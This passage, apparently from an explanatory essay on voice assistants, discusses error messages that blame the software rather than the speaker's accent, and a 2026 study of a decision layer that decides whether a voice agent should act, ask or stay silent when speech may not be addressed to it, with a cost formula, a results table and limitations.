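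The wording of the message matters as well. Wenzel and Kaufman describe a grandmother whose phone kept calling the wrong people. Her family insisted that she was saying the commands wrong, until they visited her and found that she was saying them properly. The researchers suggest messages that blame the software. By that standard, "I'm having trouble with this recording" is better than "Please speak clearly", which implies that the speaker's accent is at fault. Their suggestions come from a study of 16 people who had already had bad experiences, and the study did not test whether such messages help.

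### Deciding whether to act

All of these alternatives assume that the user was talking to the system. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), Latif, Sandu and colleagues argue that voice agents now fail more because they act when they shouldn't than because they get the words wrong. An agent might hear "Order more milk" on television and place an order, or hear a guest say "Unlock the door" and unlock it. The transcript may be perfect in both cases, so its confidence score would not reveal the mistake.

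They propose a separate decision layer between the language model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and the layer determines whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. An action is right only if the speech was addressed to the agent, the speaker had the authority to request it, and the words were recognised correctly. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding and the three are independent, the chance that all hold is $0.95^3$, or about 86%.

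As with the threshold for rejecting a transcript, whether 86% is enough depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is right, $G$ the gain from a right action, $C$ the cost of a wrong one, $\kappa$ the effort of answering a question and $q$ the probability that a question settles the matter. If a failed question simply ends the request at no further cost, acting is better than asking when

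$$p \ge 1 - \frac{(1-q)\,G + \kappa}{G + C}.$$

With $G = 1$, $\kappa = 0.3$ and questions that always succeed, an action that is easy to undo ($C = 1$) needs a probability of 0.85, and an irreversible one ($C = 10$) needs 0.97. A probability of 0.86 would therefore be high enough to read out the weather but not to send a parcel.

Questions can also fail, which lowers the threshold for acting without asking. For the reversible action, the threshold drops to 0.75 when $q$ is 0.8, and to 0.60 when $q$ is 0.5. If the recogniser also often gets the answers of a speaker with an unfamiliar accent wrong, asking that speaker is less useful, and a system that adjusted $q$ for each user would act on weaker evidence for the people it understands worst.

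Latif and colleagues tested several versions of the layer on smart-glasses recordings, which included 500 valid requests and 582 examples of "side talk", speech meant for somebody else. Their main version uses fuzzy rules, which treat inputs such as "the speaker probably matches" as matters of degree. Under one rule, the agent asks the user a question when the speech was clearly meant for it and the action is risky, but confidence in the words is only moderate. The table compares this version with other approaches, using Qwen2-Audio as the agent and assuming that every question to a genuine user succeeds.

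| Approach | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served | Recordings that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts directly | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Threshold on transcript confidence | 36.5% | 79.0% | 24.7% |
| Best instructions in the prompt | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Decision layer | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% |
| Decision layer, judging the addressee from the transcript | 21.6% | 83.0% | 31.2% |

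The method in the second row, which is close to the ordinary rejection option, barely reduced unwanted actions. Most of the reduction came from judging by the sound whether speech was meant for the agent. Much side talk uses the same words as a request, so a transcript leaves out the most useful evidence. This weakens the third premise for agents that rely on transcript confidence alone, and supports it for agents that also use the audio.

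The layer asks a question after one recording in three, including more than a third of the side talk, where the agent interrupts people who weren't talking to it. If only 80% of questions to genuine users succeed, the layer serves 79.0% of valid requests, fewer than the 84.7% that the model with the best prompt serves without asking anything. When Latif and colleagues counted each question to a bystander as equal to a wrong low-risk action, the two approaches scored equally. They answer that designers can make the layer ask less often, and that a question takes seconds, while a parcel sent to the wrong address causes days of delay.

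Another objection is that better training will make a separate layer unnecessary. A model trained on one benchmark gave no response to 91.3% of commands from the wrong speaker, compared with 65.8% for the layer. Latif and colleagues reply that such a model still can't assess the risk of a particular action or decide when to question the user, and that its output could serve as an input to the layer. The two approaches are compatible, but the result suggests that much of the improvement could come from training.

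The experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and no real users answered the questions. The success rates for questions are assumed, and they matter most for the speakers whom recognisers serve worst. The published figures average over all speakers, so they don't show whether the layer would question or ignore people with rarer accents more often than others.
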